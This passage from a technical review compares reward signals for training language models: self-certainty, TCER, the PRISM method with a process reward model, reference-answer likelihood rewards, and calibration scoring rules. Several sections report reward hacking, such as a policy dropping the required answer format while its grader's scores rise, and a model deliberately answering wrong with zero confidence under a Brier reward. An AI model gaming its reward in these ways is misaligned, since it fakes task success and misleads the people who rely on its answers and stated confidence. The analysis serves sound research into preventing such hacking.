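Given the last two rows, the results support this particular mixture, not likelihood ratios in general. Without the factor, and with the same $k$, the reward becomes $4\log\pi_s-3\log\pi_b$, which is close to the ratio that Bayes' rule gives for ranking responses. This reward did no better than fine-tuning alone, and the weighted ratio on its own did even worse.

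TCER partly repairs the ranking. Wang and colleagues had three other language models pick the best sentences in 10,000 texts, then selected the same number of sentences from each text by reward. Selecting by plain confidence recovered 20.7% of the sentences the models had picked, and selecting by TCER recovered 35.8%. However, this test compares sentences within a text, while training has to compare whole responses.

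The correction also slows the loss of variety but doesn't stop it, since the policy's entropy still fell during training. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that TCER favours more varied text. But it drops the log-likelihood term and treats every log-ratio as positive, so the training curves are better evidence.

The method needs two frozen models, which ran on two GPUs in addition to the 16 in the main cluster. The curated writing is outside information, and Wang and colleagues also add a reference text to each group of responses during training, although they describe the method as working without external supervision. Removing the reference texts lowered the average score by only 0.7 points.

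### A second model that checks the steps

A process reward model is a separate model that grades the individual steps of a solution. It adds outside information about what a sound step looks like, but doesn't need the answers to the policy's training problems. Ghimire and colleagues used GenPRM-7B, which writes a critique of a solution before grading each paragraph.

Ghimire and colleagues first measured how well different scores separated right from wrong solutions to 500 MATH problems. For the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance, while GenPRM's grades had an AUROC of 0.89. The paper reports these figures as effect sizes from a Mann–Whitney test, which are equivalent to AUROCs here. Because the figures pool solutions to different problems, they may understate how useful self-certainty is for comparing solutions to the same problem, where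 Kang and colleagues found that it helped.

Their method, PRISM, normalises the two rewards separately within each group of responses and adds them:

$$A=\gamma A_{\text{self-certainty}}+A_{\text{process}}$$

Training on self-certainty made the policy put its final answers in the required box more reliably. When Ghimire and colleagues trained on GenPRM's grades alone, the policy gradually stopped using the box. The accuracy checker marked the unboxed answers wrong, but GenPRM's grades kept rising. In the combined run with the 3-billion-parameter model, $\gamma$ shrank from 1 to 0, so self-certainty mattered most at the start.

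The table gives accuracy in percent for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Reward | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: MATH500 | 3B: Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| Process grades | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| PRISM | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
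| Correct answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |

PRISM performed nearly as well as training on correct answers, and sometimes better. Ghimire and colleagues report that it beat self-certainty by 34 points on average, but most of this comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, which had collapsed under self-certainty. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PRISM's lead was only 3.4 points on MATH500 and 1.1 on Minerva. Its lead on GSM8K was much larger, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained on correct answers did worse there than the 3-billion-parameter one. Formatting probably explains part of that gap.

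GenPRM corrects the ranking only to the extent that its judgements are sound. The policy's confidence also became more informative after PRISM training, with self-certainty reaching an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the model that had collapsed. But the method does not limit the optimisation, and Ghimire and colleagues warn that a policy could learn errors that GenPRM misses. The method also takes a lot of compute, because a 7-billion-parameter model has to write a critique of every response.

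### The likelihood of a known answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards based on the likelihood of a reference answer, including those used by two 2025 methods, VeriFree and RLPR. VeriFree uses the raw probability of the reference answer, and RLPR uses the average probability of its tokens. The table shows accuracy on MATH, with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1, for models trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

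| Reward | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| Raw probability, as in VeriFree | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 44.0 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 47.3 |

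With greedy decoding, every likelihood reward slightly outperformed the usual right-or-wrong reward, but with sampling, the log-probability reward did 7 to 11 points worse than the right-or-wrong reward. The log-probability reward heavily penalises a policy for giving the reference answer almost no probability, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

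The same property makes the log-probability useful for long answers. If better reasoning raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the raw probability rises by only 0.001, while the log-probability rises by 6.9. On proofs and general instructions, which have long reference answers, raw probabilities were too small to provide a useful signal. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtracted each group's average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which would have scaled up the tiny differences.

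The log-probability reward did improve predictions of those long answers, but the models almost stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5, which is about the length of the formatting alone. On proofs, Llama's perplexity fell from 3.62 to 3.04, exactly as it did under ordinary fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning. The gradient shows how training can continue to improve without any reasoning:

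$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a^{*}\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(a^{*}\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term changes which reasoning $z$ the policy writes, and the second trains it directly on the reference answer $a^{*}$. Once the reasoning is gone, the first term has little effect, and the policy learns mostly from the second.

Before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning, so rewarding log-probability would push a policy towards shorter reasoning. On mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered. For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. They note that an earlier study using a related reward beat fine-tuning on long answers after about ten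 times as much training.

Scoring a reference answer fixes the ranking, because the policy can't choose which answer gets scored. But paraphrases are still a problem. If the reference is "Canberra.", reasoning that leads the policy to write "It is Canberra." gets less credit. For long answers, a high likelihood shows that the policy can predict the reference, but not that its own answers are good.

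Scoring takes little computation because it needs only one pass over the reference, and the policy doesn't have to write an answer of its own. The main requirement is a written reference answer for every prompt, though ordinary text can sometimes take its place. In RLP, a method described by He and colleagues, a model reasons before predicting the next token of an existing document and earns a reward based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction.

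### Confidence scored against outcomes

When a checker can grade every answer, it can also grade the model's confidence. The model writes an answer and states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, then earns $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. The pair $f, g$ is a proper scoring rule if the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. The negative Brier score, with $f(c)=-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$, is one example.

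A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its confidence accurately, but not necessarily for answering correctly. Under the Brier score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence has an expected score of −0.25. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible score.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids it by adding 1 point for a right answer. An honest model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

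$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The expected reward is never negative and rises with $p$, so the model always does better by improving its answer. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward becomes $2p^2-p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions.

Tan and colleagues prove a general condition. A reward gives no incentive to hack if and only if

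$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\leq 0\quad\text{for all }c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\geq g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence approaches zero. The first part ensures that honest confidence is optimal and that greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The second means that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. With a double Brier score, $f(0)=-1$ and $g(0)=0$, so the reward fails this test.

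RLCR's reward is also closely related to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, which has a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. Tan and colleagues show that a reward meets the condition if it adds up these scores over all thresholds $t$ below the stated confidence, using any non-negative weights that keep the total finite. Weights of $2(1-t)$ give exactly RLCR's reward.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with each of several rewards. Accuracy was measured on HotpotQA questions with some of the source texts removed, and on the easier problems in DeepMath-103K.

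| Reward | If right | If wrong | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Brier score only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Double Brier score | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Logarithmic score | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

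With the Brier score alone, the model learned to get everything wrong. With the double Brier score, HotpotQA accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. On another mathematics dataset, BigMath, the same reward barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time, so a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a flaw in its reward.

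RLCR's reward kept accuracy close to that of the correctness-only reward. On BigMath, it also left the model well calibrated, whereas correctness-only training left it overconfident. RLCR's reward improves calibration but relies on the checker to rank right answers above wrong ones. It needs a known answer for every training prompt and adds negligible computation.

The penalty for confident mistakes keeps stated confidence accurate, but applying it requires a checker. If a developer trained confidence this way on labelled problems and then used it as the reward on unlabelled ones, the policy could raise its reward by always claiming to be certain. Hathidara's experiment with agents also showed that better stated confidence doesn't guarantee better likelihoods.
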